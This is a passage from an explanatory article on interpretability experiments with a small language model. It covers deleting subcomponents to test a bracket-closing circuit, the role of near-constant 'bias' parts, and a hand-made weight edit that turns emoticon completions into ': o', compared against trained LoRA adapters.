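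The adversarial test doesn't settle how many parts the model really uses either. The adversary can still combine small, accidental effects among the hundreds of active subcomponents when it has only one prompt to attack, and some of the 150 parts may be there only to block such combinations. The 95 parts shared with the prince circuit suggest that much of the circuit isn't accidental, although the two prompts share the words "The" and "lost". A better test would use one set of masks to attack many sentences of this kind, such as "The queen lost" and "The actress lost". Parts needed only to withstand noise on one prompt could then drop out, while those that regularly help produce "her" should remain.

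## Checking the scores by altering the original model: a closing bracket and an emoticon

Adversarial masks are optimised to do as much damage as possible, so the results may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. A simpler check is to subtract a few subcomponents from the original weights, leave everything else unchanged and run the model. This test involves no optimiser, and the rest of the network, including any backup heads, can respond freely. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a prompt where the model has to close a bracket. In another experiment, they rewrote one subcomponent to change how the model completes emoticons.

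### Deleting the strongest parts

The prompt is "< u , v >", a common way to write an inner product. After "v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, so it must still have information about the "<" three tokens earlier.

Pruning with adversarial masks left a circuit of 158 parts, and pruning with ordinary masks left 14. The penalty used for the smaller circuit was only twice as strong as for the larger one, rather than 11 times as strong as it was for "her", so the sizes are easier to compare here. Most of the 158 parts seem to specialise in closing brackets or other delimiters. That is a lot for one symbol, since the model has only about 10,000 live subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that closing delimiters may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well.

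In both circuits, the two strongest edges into ">" come from 3.mlp.down:1414, in the fourth layer's MLP, and 2.mlp.down:1560, in the third layer's MLP. The researchers deleted these from the original model, then deleted the circuit's attention outputs at "v", one layer at a time.

| Deleted from the original model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One of the two MLP subcomponents | 0.158 |
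| The other | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |
| Second layer's attention outputs (5) | 0.015 |
| Third layer's attention outputs (14) | 0.02 |
| Fourth layer's attention outputs, except one (2 of 3) | 0.498 |

The two MLP subcomponents show little sign of redundancy. Deleting one divides the odds of ">" by 6.4, and deleting the other divides them by 3.8. If these effects were independent, deleting both would divide the odds by about 24, and it actually divides them by 25. Single deletions therefore predict the joint effect well here, unlike in GPT-2 small, where backups compensated for most of the damage from deleting name movers.

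The near-perfect match is slightly surprising, because 2.mlp.down:1560 also feeds the parts that drive 3.mlp.down:1414, so multiplying the two effects counts that route twice. Either the route contributes little, or something else in the network offsets the double counting.

### Where the lost probability goes

The attention outputs of the second and third layers look equally necessary if we consider only the probability of ">", but not if we also consider the rest of the output distribution.

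Without the third layer's outputs, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but the wrong kind. The probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, and that of ");" from 0.004 to 0.052. Together they gain 0.308, more than half of the probability that ">" loses. This is good evidence that the deleted parts carry information about which bracket is open.

Without the second layer's outputs, the model makes no clear prediction. Its top choice is the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056. The deletion may have removed information about the bracket, or it may have damaged the model's calculations more generally. Deleting five other live outputs from the same layer would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

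The edges in the 158-part circuit suggest that attention in the second layer carries information from "<" to "v", partly through the model's general mechanism for attending to recent tokens and partly through a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and brackets. One of the five outputs is active mainly while an angle bracket remains open, and another is active on markup and code in general. At "v", these outputs appear to help activate two query subcomponents in the third layer that match keys on opening delimiters, so the third layer's attention to "<" depends partly on the second layer's output.

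None of the queries at "v" seems to depend on the comma, so the model might also close the bracket straight after "u". It does, with ">" as its top prediction there at a probability of 0.119. After the comma, it doesn't predict a closing bracket. This check requires no change to the model, but it is weak because many other explanations of bracket closing would also allow ">" after "u".

### Two tests that disagree

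Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-part circuit and measured the probability of ">" under two kinds of mask.

| Where the five outputs are missing | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Original model, with everything else intact | 0.015 |
| Circuit, with adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Circuit, with its scores used as masks | About 1.000 |

The five outputs don't matter by the ordinary test in the last row, but the original model can't close the bracket without them. As with "her", using the scores as masks removes most of the support for other tokens, so the remaining parts can easily make ">" the top prediction.

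The 14-part circuit shows the risk of relying on that test. The researchers describe 11 of its parts, none of which belongs to the second layer's attention. In their description, information about "<" reaches a value subcomponent in the third layer either through the first layer's MLP or directly from the token's embedding. It then passes through attention outputs to the MLPs that favour ">". Both circuits would pass a check that deleted only the two strongest MLP subcomponents, because both contain them. Deleting the second layer's attention is a better test because the explanations based on the two circuits differ on its role.

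The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 isn't independent confirmation, because an adversary could nearly recreate the deletion from the original model by leaving everything else intact. A good adversary should therefore always get the probability down to about 0.015. The deletion from the original model is stronger evidence against ordinary masks, because nobody had optimised that deletion to cause harm.

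### A necessary part that explains little

The researchers kept one attention output in the fourth layer, 3.attn.o:806. Deleting the other two hardly affected the prediction, but deleting this one essentially destroyed it. They call it a "bias" subcomponent. A bias is a constant that a network adds to a calculation whatever the input, and a subcomponent can act like one if its output is nearly the same for every input.

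Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(s + b − 10). The signal s is 3 when an angle bracket is open and 0 otherwise, while b is always 9. The neuron outputs 2 when a bracket is open and 0 when it isn't. If we delete b, the neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so the model loses the distinction. Deleting s has the same effect, so b is as necessary as s by this test. But b is the same whether or not a bracket is open, so only s explains why the model predicts ">" here and not elsewhere.

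Bushnaq and colleagues think 3.attn.o:806 probably matters because it sets the typical size of later activations. This is an interpretation based on its strong edges to many later parts. One could test it directly by replacing the part's output with its average over many texts. If the model still closed the bracket, the part would be supplying little more than a constant.

That test would require choosing a replacement value, which splitting up the weights was meant to avoid. But subtracting a subcomponent's weights already replaces its output with zero. If that output is almost never near zero, later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training. Activation patching from a prompt with a different bracket would avoid this problem, but it would give such a subcomponent a score close to zero.

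In the third layer, the output 2.attn.o:735 seems to play a similar role. However, removing all the circuit's other outputs from that layer still reduced the probability of ">" to below 0.001 under adversarial masks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the fourth layer's 0.498, which comes from the original model. But the shift towards ")" and "]" also suggests that the third layer's attention supplies more than a constant.

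### Making every emoticon look surprised

A score can also guide a change to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ": o", without changing how it handles other text. Making it predict "o" after every colon would have affected other text too, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

The third layer's MLP output matrix has at least six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and show little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters. The researchers edited one of these, 2.mlp.down:2359. The web version of their work gives its automatically generated description as "punctuation marks starting an emoticon".

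They kept the direction V that the subcomponent reads and replaced the direction U that it writes:

new U = −α × (direction for "o")

The direction for "o" is the unit vector in the residual stream that raises the logit of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this subcomponent reads a negative number at the start of an emoticon. With α = 3 and a reading of −4, it would write −3 × −4 = 12 in the direction for "o". It would write nothing at an ordinary colon where it reads 0.

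The edited weights act on every token, regardless of the causal importance scores. Some subcomponents are active but unimportant on a token, and later layers that are unaffected by such a subcomponent's original output may be affected by the replacement. An importance of 0 before the edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit is harmless on that token. This edit relies on the stronger condition that the subcomponent reads very little outside emoticons.

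### Comparison with a trained edit

To measure success, the researchers took the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active. They measured side effects with the KL divergence between the original and edited models, in two places:

- on the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each token where the subcomponent is important, using 50 examples kept out of training
- on tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent isn't important

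The comparison method was to train low-rank adapters (LoRAs) on the same MLP matrix. LoRAs are a standard way to adjust a model by adding a learned low-rank matrix to its weights. Training rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the output on the surrounding tokens. The table shows which method had the better trade-off between predicting "o" and avoiding side effects.

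| Examples used to train the adapter | Nearby tokens | Tokens across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter | Manual edit |
| 947 | Adapter | Adapter |

With only ten examples, the adapter learned not to change the surrounding text but caused more side effects elsewhere than the manual edit. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. An adapter is therefore the better choice for someone who has enough examples and only wants the model to write "o".

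Bushnaq and colleagues think manual edits are more promising when labelled examples are hard to get, or when someone wants to understand the change. The comparison doesn't fully test the methods when labels are scarce, because they used the subcomponent's importance scores to find the adapters' training examples. The decomposition helped both methods, and using it to collect training data may be more useful than editing the weights by hand.

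The manual edit could probably be improved. It was the first method tried, and the model's fourth layer still processes the altered stream before the output. A direction that raises the logit of "o" while disturbing that layer less might have fewer side effects.

The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, and they call the example "cherry picked". Its success tells us little about how often such an edit would work. The measure of success also counts only tokens where the edited subcomponent is active. If the model recognises some emoticons through the other five subcomponents alone, the experiment would not count a failure to turn those into surprised faces. It would even count a success on them as a side effect wherever the edited subcomponent's importance was 0.

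### High scores and low scores

Deletion and editing test different claims about a subcomponent. Deleting the MLP parts showed that the model needed them to close this bracket, and the other tokens that gained probability hinted at what those parts do. The emoticon edit showed that the subcomponent's reading direction picks out the start of an emoticon well enough to control what follows. Because the edit replaced what the subcomponent wrote, it didn't show whether the model needed the original. There are five similar subcomponents in the same matrix, so deleting this one might hardly affect the model's predictions of smiley faces.

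Both experiments also started from parts with high scores, so they could reveal a part that VPD had wrongly scored as important but not one wrongly scored as unimportant. Missing an important part is the more serious mistake for a short explanation, which has to leave out thousands of parts with a score of 0. A simple test would be to delete the emoticon subcomponent without writing anything in its place, then measure the KL divergence on the tokens where its score is 0. If those scores are right, the output there should hardly change. Repeating this for a random sample of subcomponents, and for groups of them, would test the low scores in the original model without relying on examples that looked promising.
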